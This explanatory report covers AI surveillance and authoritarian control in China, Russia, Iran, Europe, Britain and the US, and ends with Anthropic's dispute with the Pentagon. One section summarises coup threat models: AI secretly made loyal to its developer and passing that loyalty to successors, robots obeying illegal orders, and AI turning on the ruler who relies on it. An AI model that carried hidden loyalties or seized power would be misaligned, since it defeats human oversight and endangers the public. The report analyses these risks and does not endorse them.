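The drop in recorded protests may reflect censorship more than a fall in protest. On 12 February 2026 China's internet regulator told platforms to remove or hide content that "incites negative feelings". Freedom House's *China Dissent Monitor* (2026) estimates that the number of protest posts on Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok, then fell by about half. The Monitor gets much of its information from social media, so it would record fewer protests even if just as many took place, though this does not prove that the true number held steady.

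Censors were already deleting many posts about protests. When Freedom House checked 2,970 such posts on Douyin from the second half of 2025, two-thirds had disappeared. Changes in how quickly censors delete posts, or in how well researchers find them, could therefore skew the trend in recorded protests in either direction. Part of the 2025 increase was probably real, because it fits the state of the economy. Protests over unpaid wages were 60% more common in the four months before the 2026 Lunar New Year than in the same months a year earlier.

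Most of these protests are about local grievances. Homeowners led 36% of those recorded in the second quarter of 2026, workers 24% and rural residents 18%. Over half of the homeowners' protests were about the companies that manage their buildings, often over high fees or misuse of shared maintenance funds.

### November 2022

In October 2022 Peng Lifa hung banners on a bridge in Beijing, criticising Xi Jinping and China's Covid-19 restrictions. The police detained him, and CIVICUS Monitor reports that he received a nine-year sentence in July 2025. Protests against lockdowns had been growing for months. On 24 November a fire in an apartment building in Urumqi, the capital of Xinjiang, killed ten people, and many Chinese people believed that lockdown barriers had stopped residents from escaping. Within days, crowds protested in Shanghai, Beijing and other cities. Many held up blank sheets of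 paper to represent what they were not allowed to say, and some openly criticised the national leadership.

China's surveillance system failed to prevent these protests, although they are the ones it might most have been expected to stop. One reason may be that the police had no central organiser to arrest. People all over the country had lived under lockdown, so they did not need a leader to tell them what they had in common. Carrozza and colleagues also point out that a post can reach a huge audience within hours, before censors remove it, and that people can infer from its removal that something important has happened.

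The system was more useful to the police afterwards, when they tracked down the masked protesters whom Ryan and colleagues describe. The police could have used phone records or identity-card scans to work out who had been near a protest without seeing their faces.

In early December the government abandoned most of its Covid-19 restrictions. The spread of the virus and the cost of lockdowns were also reasons to do this, but protesters could reasonably think that they had helped. Someone deciding whether to join the next protest had therefore learned that protesting might work and that a mask might not prevent a visit from the police. The first lesson raises *B* and the second raises *q*, so together they could increase or reduce later protest.

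### How protest can rise under surveillance

A rising number of protests does not show that surveillance has failed, because nobody can count the protests that would have happened without it. Suppose that, without surveillance, people's grievances would lead to 4,000 protests one year and 6,000 the next. If surveillance prevents 20% of them in the first year and 25% in the second, the number that take place rises by 41%, from 3,200 to 4,500, even though surveillance has become more effective.

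Surveillance may also add to people's grievances. If Xu is right that it leads officials to spend less on welfare, some people who would otherwise have stayed at home will have a new reason to protest. Carrozza and colleagues suggest that monitoring and censorship can erode trust in the government, and they cite research linking lower trust to more protest.

Repression can also backfire once a protest has begun. In June 2026 several dozen people in Chongqing protested about a man accused of adopting cats and dogs to torture and kill them. Freedom House reports that when the police detained some of the protesters, more residents joined, and the demonstration lasted four days before a crackdown ended it. In August 2025 the police broke up a protest by hundreds of people in Jiangyou, Sichuan province, over the bullying of a teenage girl. Thousands came out that evening, and some chanted "give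 us back democracy". Freedom House has recorded at least 30 large protests since 2024 that began with harm to a person or animal, and a watchlist of past organisers is little help in predicting such protests.

The number of protests is also a poor measure of how much they threaten the government. Homeowners arguing with a management company already know their neighbours, and the local authorities may tolerate their protest for an afternoon. A campaign linking homeowners in 50 cities would need people to travel, exchange messages and recruit strangers, and each step gives the police a chance to identify the organisers. China could therefore have thousands of small protests a year while surveillance prevents most attempts to link them.

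## Whether AI makes rulers less dependent on officials, police and honest reports

AI can already do much of the listening, reading and searching that secret police once did themselves. It does far less of the work that follows, such as finding out where someone is or detaining them, and China still relies on millions of informants and officials for that. Soldiers and police can still refuse orders, though more advanced AI could change this. AI also hasn't solved an older problem for dictators, that frightened people and ambitious officials don't tell them the truth.

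### Listening to a whole country

The Stasi, East Germany's secret police, had 91,015 full-time staff and 189,000 informers by 1988, according to BStU, the German agency that looked after its files. In a country of about 16 million people (DW, *Citizen Spies*, 2008), that was about one full-time employee for every 176 people, and one employee or informer for every 57.

Even this was not enough to listen to everyone. By the early 1980s the department that tapped telephones had taken on so much work abroad that it lacked the staff and equipment for its domestic orders, according to the Stasi-Mediathek, an online collection of the secret police's documents. Bugging homes was also laborious. Staff summarized or transcribed the conversations they heard, and a loud radio or a running tap could make a recording useless, according to another page of the collection.

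If everyone in a country of 16 million spent an hour a day on the phone, they would have 8 million hours of conversation a day, since each call has two people on it. Listening to all of it would take a million officers working eight-hour days, about 11 times the Stasi's full-time staff.

Software could transcribe the calls and an LLM could read them. At 150 words a minute, an hour of talk comes to 9,000 words, or roughly 12,000 tokens, the pieces of words in which LLMs process text. Prices vary a great deal between models, but suppose that transcription costs 10 cents per hour of speech and the LLM costs $1 per million tokens. The daily bill would be

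8,000,000 × ($0.10 + 12,000 × $1 / 1,000,000) ≈ $900,000

That is about $330 million a year, or $20 per person. Paying a million listeners $10,000 a year each would cost $10 billion, so the software would still be much cheaper even if actual prices were ten times higher.

The police would still have to handle the software's alerts. If calls last ten minutes on average, there are 48 million a day, and software that flags one in a thousand produces 48,000 alerts. An officer who spends half an hour on each can check 16 a day, so checking them all takes 3,000 officers. If they dismiss nine-tenths of the alerts, and two officers spend a day investigating each of the rest, the police need another 9,600. In this example, AI replaces nearly all the listeners, and most of the remaining officers do field investigations.

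### What China still needs people for

The political scientist Minxin Pei argues in his book *The Sentinel State* (2024) that China's surveillance relies mainly on labour and organisation, and that technology adds to them. Much of his evidence comes from local government yearbooks, which sometimes contain more than officials probably meant to reveal. China Leadership Monitor's *CLM Insights Interview with Minxin Pei* (2024) gives his estimate of the number of ordinary informants, and Kuo's interview for The Diplomat, *‘The Sentinel State’* (2024), gives his estimate for the police bureau responsible for domestic security.

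| | East Germany, late 1980s | China, Pei's estimates |
|---|---|---|
| Full-time secret police | 91,015 (0.6% of the population) | about 100,000 (0.007%) |
| Informers | 189,000 (1.2%) | 9.8 to 15.4 million (0.7% to 1.1%) |

The comparison is rough because the Stasi also spied abroad and investigated crimes, while the Chinese figures leave out the Ministry of State Security and the police's own specialised informants. But the two countries differ far more in full-time staff than in the share of people who inform. China would need 8.4 million secret police to match East Germany's ratio.

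Pei attributes the difference in staff mainly to how the work is organised rather than to AI. The Communist Party spreads the work among universities, state-owned companies and neighbourhood committees, which often pay for it themselves. Party committees at every level coordinate them. Most ordinary informants are unpaid.

Much of their work is hard to automate. Someone has to confirm that a person on a watchlist is at home, because a camera cannot recognise a well-covered face and the person can go out without their phone. Around sensitive dates, such as the annual meeting of the national legislature, local authorities may assign five people to watch one important target. Pei estimates that between 7.3 and 12.7 million people are on the two main police and Party watchlists. If 1% of 10 million listed people each needed five watchers, that would take 500,000 watchers, equal to a quarter of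 China's uniformed police.

Pei expects the system to struggle if economic stagnation drives another 1% of the population into protest or other activity that the authorities want to watch. Local governments pay about 85% of domestic security costs, and surveillance equipment needs constant maintenance, such as camera cleaning. More automation could therefore leave the police dependent on budgets that shrink when discontent rises.

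There is some evidence that AI saves police labour. Beraja and colleagues found that Chinese police departments hired fewer people after buying facial recognition and shifted towards more skilled desk jobs. This is roughly what one would expect from the telephone example, with fewer people gathering information and more interpreting it. But their figures cover only police staff, so they don't show whether the police also need fewer unpaid informants.

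Pei says that outsiders know little about how the high-tech part of the system works because its details are secret, so his evidence that labour is important is better than his evidence that technology is less important. His book also appeared a year before Chinese police bureaus began announcing that they had adopted DeepSeek, and an LLM that can read informants' reports might make each informant more useful.

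New tools can also create work for officials. Human Rights Watch reported that an official in Xinjiang described colleagues who had worked so hard to keep up with the IJOP that their eyes were "tired and reddened".

### When soldiers refuse

A ruler with plenty of police can still lose power if they stop obeying. Pei told Kuo that a dictatorship in crisis may not survive by force because it cannot rely on its security forces, especially the army. In the well-documented case of Romania in 1989, Ceauşescu fell after the army refused to keep using force. More information about the crowd in Bucharest, even a list of everyone in it, would not have helped him by then.

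Preventive repression makes this kind of refusal less likely to matter. Detaining one organiser at night takes only a few officers, and they do not have to fire on a crowd that might include their neighbours. If surveillance stops the crowd from forming, it can therefore reduce a ruler's dependence on loyal soldiers without replacing any of them.

If AI surveillance fails to prevent mass protests, rulers still depend on people who will obey orders to suppress them. *The Limits of Authoritarian AI* (Anastasopoulos and Lian, 2026) describes how, after the protests that began in 2022, Iran installed AI-driven street cameras to enforce its dress code for women. In January 2026, millions of people protested across all 31 provinces. The regime survived by using live ammunition and foreign militias, and the death toll may have exceeded 30,000. The foreign fighters may have been more willing to shoot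 because they had fewer ties to the protesters.

A soldier thinking of refusing an order faces much the same problem as someone deciding whether to join a march. His commanders can punish him if he refuses alone, but they may have to give in if most of his unit refuses. He therefore needs to find out what the others think, and software that reads soldiers' messages makes it dangerous to ask. Police platforms can also monitor the officials who use them, as the IJOP in Xinjiang does by scoring officials and recording their locations. This makes open refusal riskier, though officers there still filed false reports.

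Automation may also make people less inclined to refuse orders. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (2026) argues that AI can obscure who is accountable for authoritarian practices. An officer who detains someone because the system flagged them may feel that he did not make the decision.

An operation that needs fewer people is also easier to keep secret. Suppose that everyone who knows about an illegal detention programme has a 2% chance of exposing it, independently of the others. If *n* people know, the chance that at least one of them talks is

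1 − 0.98^*n*

This is about 87% with 100 people and about 10% with five. Much of what outsiders know about the IJOP came from leaked documents and former insiders, so a version that needed only a few operators might have stayed hidden for much longer.

### Soldiers that cannot refuse

Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, gives the most detailed argument that AI could remove the need for human loyalty. They argue that people's reluctance to follow illegal or unethical orders has been a crucial check on power, and that this check would disappear if machines that obey one leader replaced soldiers, officials and other workers.

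Such loyalty could arise without anyone planning a coup from the start. In one of the report's invented scenarios, an army under pressure from a foreign rival rushes to deploy robot soldiers. Their makers train them to obey both the law and the head of state but do not make clear which comes first when the two conflict, so the robots may carry out some illegal orders. A coup would not require an army made up entirely of machines, because past coups have succeeded with only a few battalions when other forces could not intervene.

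The argument also applies to civilians. Strikes put pressure on a government or an employer because the work stops. If machines can do all the work at a factory, a strike there won't stop it, even if nobody censors the organisers' messages or recognises them on camera.

These scenarios require AI that outperforms top human experts at tasks such as developing weapons, and most require armies or governments to rely on it widely. The most extreme ones also require robots that can fully replace soldiers. Current surveillance systems do not replace soldiers, and evidence about cameras in China is little help in predicting how a robot army would behave. But the check on rulers could weaken gradually, because each job a machine takes over leaves one fewer person who can refuse to do it.

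Forethought proposes that governments buy military AI from several suppliers, require it to follow the law, and prevent any one person from directing enough of it to seize power. It designed these safeguards for democracies. In an authoritarian regime, the ruler may decide what the law says. He still has a selfish reason to use several suppliers, because a sole supplier might turn his military AI against him.

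### Power for whoever runs the machines

A ruler who replaces 10,000 soldiers with robots depends instead on the engineers who build, update and repair the robots. Forethought considers how those engineers, or more likely the head of their company, could betray him. A developer could secretly make an AI system that is loyal to the developer and passes that loyalty on to its successors. In another invented scenario, the head of a national AI project does this and then uses the army's robots to depose the president.

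The AI might also turn on the ruler. A comment on *AI-enabled coups*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that anyone who seizes power with AI has to trust it, because it would be hard to keep human forces in reserve to control it. If the AI's goals differ from the ruler's, he may have made it easy for the AI to take power instead.

Automation may not make rulers safer, but it could still concentrate power. If 50 engineers replace 10,000 soldiers, the ruler may be just as vulnerable to betrayal, but far fewer people could refuse an order to attack the public. An engineer who overthrows him may also need public support no more than he did.

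A case from Henan province shows on a small scale how automated control can empower the people who operate it. During the pandemic, China gave people green, yellow or red health codes on their phones, which determined whether they could travel or enter public places. In 2022, after a corruption scandal at rural banks, depositors wanted to travel to protest. Anastasopoulos and Lian report that local officials apparently stopped them by turning their codes red. A few officials could do from a computer what might otherwise have needed police at every station. Using the codes this way also undermined people's trust in the public health system behind them.

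National leaders face a similar risk from their own security services. Pei explains to Kuo that only the police have access to the Skynet camera network. Local Party committees are responsible for Sharp Eyes, but the police have full access to that as well. The Party therefore cannot control the police by withholding footage, and has to rely on the committees that supervise them. Pei told the China Leadership Monitor that only insiders pose a plausible threat to Xi Jinping's rule. If he is right, the gaps between China's local systems may benefit Xi in one way, by making it harder for any one police chief to watch the whole country and its leaders.

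### What frightened people hide

Rulers also depend on other people for accurate information. They want to know how many critics they have and to stop those critics from finding one another. Punishing criticism helps keep critics apart but makes them harder to count, because people stop saying what they think. Political scientists often call this the dictator's dilemma.

Suppose 60 of the 100 workers at a factory are angry about their pay, but only five dare to say so. A ruler who counts complaints will conclude that nearly all of them are content. If a strike then grows too large for the police to punish everyone, the other 55 may join it and surprise him. Farrell (2023), in *Fully automated data driven authoritarianism ain't what it's cracked up to be*, gives East Germany and Tunisia as examples of regimes that fell to crises they had not expected. Fear of such surprises helps explain why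 some dictatorships run secret opinion polls or let people submit petitions.

Anastasopoulos and Lian note that local officials may also distort their reports, leaving out incidents when Beijing demands stability and exaggerating threats when it demands vigilance. A national database that combines these reports would contain the same omissions and exaggerations.

*Spirals of Delusion* (Farrell, Newman and Wallace, Foreign Affairs, 2022) argues that AI is unlikely to fix this and may make it worse. Software that learns from false reports will repeat them, and its results can influence which data officials collect next. For example, police might have 60 reports of dissent from one town and 40 from another that is equally discontented, only because they sent more officers to the first. A model trained on these reports would recommend sending 60% of officers to the first town again. If each officer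 finds the same amount of dissent wherever he goes, next year's reports will also split 60 to 40, and the model will seem to have been right.

Biased software can produce the same loop in a democracy, but journalists, courts and the people it harms have a better chance of exposing the mistake there. Farrell later called the essay's arguments "plausibility claims" rather than established findings.

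Repression can also affect whom a ruler listens to. *Why Did Putin Invade Ukraine?* presents a mathematical model in which repression reduces the immediate threat to a dictator but raises what he would lose if he fell. He therefore cares more about his subordinates' loyalty and less about their competence, which makes bad decisions more likely. The model is about repression in general, not AI, but if AI makes repression cheaper and rulers use more of it, the same reasoning suggests they may get worse advice.

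### A test on ten million posts

The political scientist Eddie Yang tested part of this argument using about 10 million posts from Weibo, a Chinese social media platform. According to Farrell, Yang scored the posts with a model that a Chinese social media company had used to detect politically sensitive content. Yang asked whether self-censorship leaves such software with too few examples of the speech it is meant to detect.

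AI apparently does make rulers less dependent on officials, police and honest reports. However, Yang reports in *The Limits of AI for Authoritarian Control* that AI censorship became less accurate as repression increased, especially during political crises. Censors need it most during crises, because people start saying things they had previously kept to themselves. Adding more posts of the same kind barely improved the software, because they omitted the same things.

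Adding Chinese-language posts from Twitter, where people could write more freely, helped much more, though they were still an imperfect substitute. Censors in a dictatorship can thus benefit from free speech elsewhere. Yang and Roberts (2023) argue in *The Authoritarian Data Problem* that censorship and propaganda in dictatorships can also affect the output of AI that companies in democracies develop.

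This is evidence that repression makes AI less useful to repressive rulers. But the test measures how well software recognises forbidden speech, not how much rulers know about public opinion. The problem may also be smaller for LLMs, because many have been trained on text from all over the world. In *Authoritarianism Could Poison AI*, Yang argues that better algorithms, more computing power and more data will not be enough to solve it, but his own result with the Twitter posts suggests that data from the right places can at least reduce it.

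Rulers may also be able to stay in power with poor information. A commenter on Farrell's post points out that the Chinese Communist Party has ruled since 1949, mostly without such software, by relying on local officials and informants. The commenter attributes its survival largely to a cohesive elite and close ties between the Party and the army, both products of revolution and civil war. On this view, ignorance of public opinion endangers a regime mainly when its insiders are already divided.

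### Watching what people do

The historian Yuval Noah Harari has taken the opposite view. According to Farrell's summary, Harari argued in 2018 that dictatorships' desire to concentrate information in one place, which was a handicap in the 20th century, could become an advantage with AI. Governments would collect vast amounts of data about what people say and do, and use it to work out what those people want and to manipulate them.

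Data about behaviour could reveal things that people are afraid to say. If a factory stops paying wages, its workers' bank records will show it even if nobody complains, so Beijing could check a local official's claim that all wages have been paid without relying on him or his staff. A police laboratory in Xinjiang seems to have had a similar idea, which Human Rights Watch calls "reality mining". Supporters of reality mining consider data from phones and checkpoints more accurate than what people say about themselves. It is not known whether the laboratory's research worked.

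People can change their behaviour as well as their words. Anastasopoulos and Lian cite Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being good once it becomes a target. If the police treat evening gatherings of phones as a warning sign, organisers will leave their phones at home. An employer who knows that officials check bank transfers could pay the wages and then make workers return part of the money in cash.

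Anastasopoulos and Lian also argue that even with better AI, rulers must choose between more false alarms and more missed threats. They expect governments to swing between the two, tightening control when they are afraid and loosening it when people get angry, as China did when it abandoned its Covid-19 restrictions, though protest was only one reason for that change. False alarms also do little to restrain a ruler who can ignore the anger they cause. Xinjiang's authorities sent to camps most of the people the IJOP flagged in one week, and they did not loosen control when innocent people suffered.

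The argument is also stronger for finding individual dissidents than for measuring discontent. Suppose software examines bank records from 1,000 factories to find those with unpaid wages. It correctly flags 90% of them, but also wrongly flags 10% of the others. If it flags 180 factories, the true share with unpaid wages, *p*, satisfies

0.9 × *p* + 0.1 × (1 − *p*) = 0.18

which gives *p* = 0.1, or about 100 factories. Half of the 180 flags are wrong, yet the government has a good estimate of how common the problem is.

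To get that estimate, the government has to know the software's error rates, which can change as employers learn to hide what they are doing. Someone has to visit a sample of factories, ask the workers whether they have been paid, and report the answers truthfully, and the workers must feel safe enough to answer.

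## Use outside China and the laws that limit it

Buyers in 136 countries have signed deals for AI surveillance technology from abroad, and the sellers include Chinese, American and German companies. In Moscow, police have used facial recognition in the metro to stop people on their way to protests. Democracies restrict these tools more, but some restrictions are only promises by the agency that uses the tools. To tell a working limit from a promise, it helps to ask who authorises a search, who can see the log of searches, who can sue, and who can switch the system off.

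### Who sells and who buys

Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2025) collected 1,636 deals from 2008 to 2021 for *Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI*. They used software to find the deals in company announcements and news reports, then had people check them. China made the most export deals, with 250, followed by the United States with 215. China also made the most deals for smart-city systems, with 158, followed by Germany with 124.

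Strong democracies (those scoring at least 7 on a scale from −10 to 10) buy more of this technology than other countries do, partly because they tend to be richer. The table covers the 100 largest economies.

| Average deals per importing country | Strong democracies | Weak democracies and autocracies |
|---|---|---|
| From all exporters | 18.2 | 8.5 |
| From China | 1.6 | 2.2 |
| From the United States | 2.4 | 0.8 |

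China therefore supplied about a quarter of the deals in weak democracies and autocracies, but only about a tenth of those in strong democracies.

Less democratic countries might simply buy more Chinese goods of every kind. To check this, the researchers compared surveillance AI with other advanced products, such as robots. For each exporting country they estimated

(*A*₁ − *A*₂) − (*F*₁ − *F*₂)

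*A* is the chance that the exporter sells surveillance AI to a given country, and *F* is the chance that it sells another advanced technology there. The subscript 1 stands for weak democracies and autocracies, and 2 for strong democracies. After allowing for distance and the size of each economy, the result was 22 percentage points for China and −1.5 points for the United States. The US result is statistically indistinguishable from zero. China's surveillance AI exports therefore lean more towards less democratic countries than its other advanced exports do.

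Weak democracies and autocracies also bought more surveillance AI from China in years when they had more unrest, much as Chinese police forces do. They did not buy more of the other technologies in those years, and strong democracies showed no such pattern. The purchases coincided with a decline in the quality of elections.

This does not show that the cameras caused the decline. A president who wants to stay in power might buy cameras, harass the opposition and close newspapers in the same year, and the next election would be less fair even without the cameras. The data also include sales to private companies, and they record what buyers ordered rather than how they used it. American companies may be less willing to announce sales to dictatorships, but Beraja and colleagues got similar results when they left the United States out.

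### A firewall managed from China

Governments can buy censorship systems too. In September 2025 activists published a huge collection of files from Geedge Networks, a Chinese company whose founder, Fang Binxing, is known as the father of China's Great Firewall. *Internet Censorship Tools Exported Along Belt and Road* (Tong and Cai, 2025) traces exports of its technology to Ethiopia, Pakistan, Myanmar and Kazakhstan.

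Geedge's product examines data as it passes through a country's network, a technique called deep packet inspection. An older filter might block only the addresses of banned sites, but this technique can also identify the type of traffic, so a government can block VPNs without knowing what their users are reading. According to Lantern, whose software helps people get around censorship, Geedge's clients can also slow connections or cut them off. People in Myanmar had very limited access to Psiphon, a tool similar to Lantern's, from June 2024 to March 2025. That fits the leaked files, although Myanmar's military government could have used other equipment as well.

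Governments that buy Geedge's censorship system do not fully control it. Global Voices' *How a Chinese company exports the Great Firewall to autocratic regimes* (2025) reports that the system relies on Geedge employees in China to manage it remotely. Students at a laboratory of the Chinese Academy of Sciences received data about the clients' internet users. The system gives a government power over its citizens, but it also lets a foreign company watch them, and the government may be unable to run its firewall if the company withdraws.

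Companies from democracies have taken part in this trade. Pakistan's national filter used equipment from Sandvine, a Canadian company. After Sandvine left, Geedge took over and reportedly reused some of Sandvine's hardware. If so, Sandvine's departure did little for Pakistani internet users, which suggests that export limits work poorly when another seller is ready to replace the first. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre (2025) has collected reports that European companies aided Geedge's exports. Thales, one of the companies named, replied that it had nothing to do with the surveillance and that Geedge's software did not depend on Thales's product.

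Carrozza and colleagues worry most about ready-made systems in countries that are still becoming authoritarian. They note that elected governments in Sri Lanka, the Philippines and Indonesia are also interested in facial recognition and tools for moderating online content. The trade data partly support this worry, since weak democracies do turn to China when they face unrest. But a government cannot import China's neighbourhood committees or its millions of informants. One that buys a camera network may be able to follow a few hundred known opponents long before it can watch a whole population.

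### Stopped on the way to a protest in Moscow

In 2017 Moscow announced that 160,000 cameras would help its police, with more than 3,000 of them connected to facial recognition, according to beSpacific's *Facial recognition is helping Putin curb dissent*, which quotes a Reuters investigation. The city added facial recognition cameras to the metro in spring 2018. Carlson, Laine and colleagues (2024) report that early tests of the system were on football fans at that year's World Cup.

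In August 2019 Nikolay Glukhin rode the metro with a life-size cardboard figure of Konstantin Kotov, an activist who faced up to five years in prison for peaceful protest. According to a summary by the Ukrainian Judiciary, Glukhin said the police identified him from social media screenshots and metro video, then used live facial recognition to find him a few days later. A Russian court convicted him of failing to notify the authorities of a one-person demonstration.

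Reuters later reviewed more than 2,000 court cases and found that cameras had played an important role in the arrests of hundreds of protesters, most of them in 2021. Reuters also reported that courts upheld about 90% of the 153 guilty verdicts that people appealed.

Police also began to stop people before they protested. Reuters' *'Face control'* (2021) reported that officers detained Georgy Malets, a photo blogger, in the metro in January 2021 while he was on his way to a rally. Masri's *Facial recognition is helping Putin curb dissent* reports that in May 2022 officers stopped Andrey Chernyshov, a bank employee, in the metro on his way to a protest, a little over a week after he had stood alone in Pushkin Square with an anti-war poster. They told him the facial recognition system had flagged him because of his political activism. They let him go without charge after a few hours, then detained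 him again later that day.

OVD-Info, a Russian human rights group, counted at least 141 preventive detentions by facial recognition in 2022. Reuters lists the dates, and 130 of the detentions fell on four days: Victory Day, Russia's National Day, Flag Day and the day after Vladimir Putin announced a partial mobilisation. As with the petitioners in China, the police needed only a list of known people and a good idea of when those people would act. Holding someone for a few hours is enough to make them miss a rally, and it takes much less work than prosecuting them.

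Most of this evidence comes from the people who were detained. Biometric Update's *Russia allegedly using facial recognition to preventatively detain protesters* says that Reuters interviewed 29 people stopped in the metro, and officers indicated to 28 of them that biometrics had identified them. Officers might exaggerate what the cameras can do in order to frighten people. But some court files mention facial recognition, so exaggeration is unlikely to explain all of these cases.

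Police soon used the lists for other purposes. During the mobilisation, the metro's cameras flagged men and women who had protested, and police tried to hand some of the men draft papers. Human Rights Watch's *Russia Uses Facial Recognition to Hunt Down Draft Evaders* (2022) describes a woman named Zhivtsova, who said the system had recognised her from a photograph police took when they detained her at an anti-war protest. In another case, the system flagged a journalist by matching him to a picture from a Telegram post about his release from detention. The officers who stopped him did not know why he was on the list, according to IPI's *Russia facial recognition software used to target journalists*.

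In July 2023 the European Court of Human Rights ruled unanimously that Russia had violated Glukhin's rights to private life and freedom of expression. *Glukhin v. Russia* (2023) says that using facial recognition to arrest peaceful protesters can deter others from protesting, and that using it live requires especially strong safeguards. It also notes that Russian law apparently did not require the police to record their use of the technology, so there might be no log to inspect.

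The judgment in *Glukhin v. Russia* still allows police to use facial recognition if detailed rules and adequate safeguards are in place (Cocito, 2024). It did little for protesters in Moscow, because Russia had stopped being bound by the European Convention on Human Rights in September 2022. Its main effect is on countries that still accept the Court's authority, where lawyers can cite it against the police.

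### Iran's dress code

Iran uses informers and linked records to enforce its compulsory headscarf rule. In March 2025 a United Nations fact-finding mission described Nazer, a mobile app that lets police and approved members of the public report a woman for not covering her hair in a vehicle. The user enters the number plate, place and time. The system then alerts the police and texts the registered owner a warning that the authorities may impound the vehicle if the offence continues. In 2024 the authorities extended the app to taxis, ambulances and public transport.

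This needs very little AI. The informer spots the violation, and a database links the license plate to the car's owner. A father who owns the car may then press his daughter to cover her hair, so the police don't need to find her. The mission also reported drones being used to watch public places and facial recognition at the gate of a university in Tehran, where students have few ways to avoid the camera.

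Equipment alone does not determine how hard a government enforces a rule. In December 2024 Iran's leadership paused a harsher dress-code law that parliament had already passed, although the cameras and the app remained. The cameras and app also did not prevent the huge protests of January 2026. When a woman in a car is reported, no independent judge has to approve the report, and she has no useful court in which to challenge it. The authorities held back in 2024 mostly because they feared how people would react.

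### The European ban and its exceptions

The European Union's AI Act bans police from using real-time remote biometric identification in public places, which in practice mostly means live facial recognition. The ban has applied since February 2025 and has three exceptions. Police may use the technology to search for missing people and particular victims of crimes such as abduction. They may also use it to counter a specific, imminent threat to life or a genuine threat of terrorism, and to find suspects in listed serious crimes that carry a maximum sentence of at least four years.

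Suppose police in an EU city want to find a kidnapper at a railway station. Their country must first have passed a law that allows such searches. The police must assess the effect on people's rights, register the system, and get permission from a judge or an independent authority. In an emergency they can start at once, but they must ask for permission within 24 hours, and stop and delete the results if it is refused. They must also notify the AI Act regulator and the data protection regulator.

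The Act restricts searches of recorded video much less than live searches. Police generally need approval within 48 hours, but not for the initial identification of a suspect in a crime. These requirements are among the Act's rules for high-risk AI, which were due to apply from August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing those rules to as late as December 2027, while leaving the ban on live searches in place. The Act does not cover systems used only for national security, and it does not stop European companies from exporting systems they may not sell in the EU.

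In March 2025 Hungary's parliament made it possible to ban Pride marches under a child-protection law, and allowed police to use facial recognition to identify people who attended a banned assembly. Those people risked a fine of up to 200,000 forints (about €500). The offence is far too minor to qualify for the AI Act's exceptions for live searches, so a live search for marchers would be illegal, but police could film the march and search the footage afterwards.

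The Act does not specify how long police would have to wait before a search no longer counts as real-time. It defines a real-time search as one that happens without significant delay, and includes short delays so that police cannot evade the ban by pausing for a moment. The distinction means little to a marcher, since the fine is the same whether the software recognises her on the street or a week later.

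The Budapest march took place anyway in June 2025, hosted by the city's mayor. Organisers estimated that well over 100,000 people came, and the police later said they would not fine participants. If identifying and fining one person took half an hour of police time, fining 100,000 would have taken 50,000 hours. The political risk probably mattered more than the workload, because mass fines would have provoked both the marchers and the EU. Neither the workload nor the political risk would have protected a smaller march in a provincial town.

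### British vans and American phones

British police often use live facial recognition from vans parked on busy streets. In the year to September 2025, the Metropolitan Police in London scanned more than three million faces this way and made 962 arrests. No act of Parliament deals specifically with the technology. Police rely instead on their general powers, together with laws on data protection, human rights and equality.

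Ed Bridges, a civil liberties campaigner, took South Wales Police to court after its facial recognition cameras probably scanned him while he was shopping and again at a protest. In 2020 the Court of Appeal ruled in his favour because the rules left officers too much freedom to decide whom to put on the watchlist and where to use the cameras. It also found that the force had not done enough to check whether the software was biased by race or sex. The force rewrote its policies and later resumed using the cameras.

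Bridges could sue without having been arrested because the police had announced where the cameras would be. It is much harder to sue over secret surveillance, because the people affected may have no way of finding out about it. In 2013 the US Supreme Court rejected a case by lawyers, journalists and human rights groups who believed the government was intercepting their communications, because they could not show that this was happening or certainly about to happen.

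In Britain the police still decide when to use the vans. A senior officer approves each deployment, and the watchlist may include people wanted for fairly minor offences. In December 2025 the government began consulting on a dedicated law that could move some of those decisions to someone outside the police.

In 2025, the technology news site 404 Media revealed that US immigration officers were using a phone app called Mobile Fortify to scan people's faces in the street. The app compares each face with photographs in government databases, including those taken when people enter the country. According to documents the site obtained, people cannot refuse the scan, and the government keeps the new photograph for 15 years, even if the person is a US citizen.

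The officer holding the phone authorises the search. Congressman Bennie Thompson said immigration officials had told his staff that officers could treat a match as definitive and disregard a birth certificate. A human check is usually meant to catch the software's errors, but officers who follow that advice would let the software override better evidence. Illinois and Chicago sued in January 2026 over the government's immigration operations, including its use of the app.

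### Anthropic and the Pentagon

A supplier can also limit how a government uses its AI. The US defence department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, has used Anthropic's Claude since 2024. Anthropic's terms allowed the department to use Claude for analysing foreign intelligence and for offensive cyber operations, but not for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare. In autumn 2025 the department asked for a contract permitting "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but refused to drop those two bans.

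Anthropic argues that some lawful surveillance would still be dangerous. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) says the government can buy detailed records of Americans' movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant. One record might show only that a phone was near a union office on a Tuesday evening. AI could combine thousands of such records into a picture of a person's life, and do the same for everybody. China's police platforms similarly join records using identity numbers. ACLU and CDT (2026), two civil liberties groups, supported Anthropic in court and described how much data the Department of War and other agencies already collect.

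The department said it had no intention of conducting mass surveillance. Fortune's *Pentagon brands Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei a liar with a God complex* (2026) suggests that the two sides may have defined surveillance differently. An agency might buy the location records of everyone near a military base and call it security research, while the people in those records might call it mass surveillance.

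The government also has an argument of principle. Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth told Anthropic that other suppliers would never have a veto over the department. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, argues that a company may criticise the government or refuse its business, but that the armed forces face too much uncertainty if a vital supplier keeps control over lawful military uses. Voters can remove a president but not a company's chief executive. But the government helps decide what is lawful, as when a single vote in Hungary's parliament made it lawful to search for Pride marchers.

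During negotiations, Hegseth threatened either to blacklist Anthropic as a risk to national security or to use an emergency law to compel it to supply Claude without restrictions. Amodei called these threats contradictory, since one implied that Claude was dangerous and the other that it was essential. On 27 February 2026 President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth announced that the department would blacklist the company. In early March the department formally designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two laws.

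The courts have disagreed. On 27 August Rita Lin, a federal judge in San Francisco, ruled that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for its views. She struck down the wider ban, one designation and an order barring defence contractors from doing business with the company. Her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) notes that the department had given Anthropic a top-secret clearance while these restrictions were in force, and was still discussing work involving its newer models. But it also says the department is free to choose another supplier.

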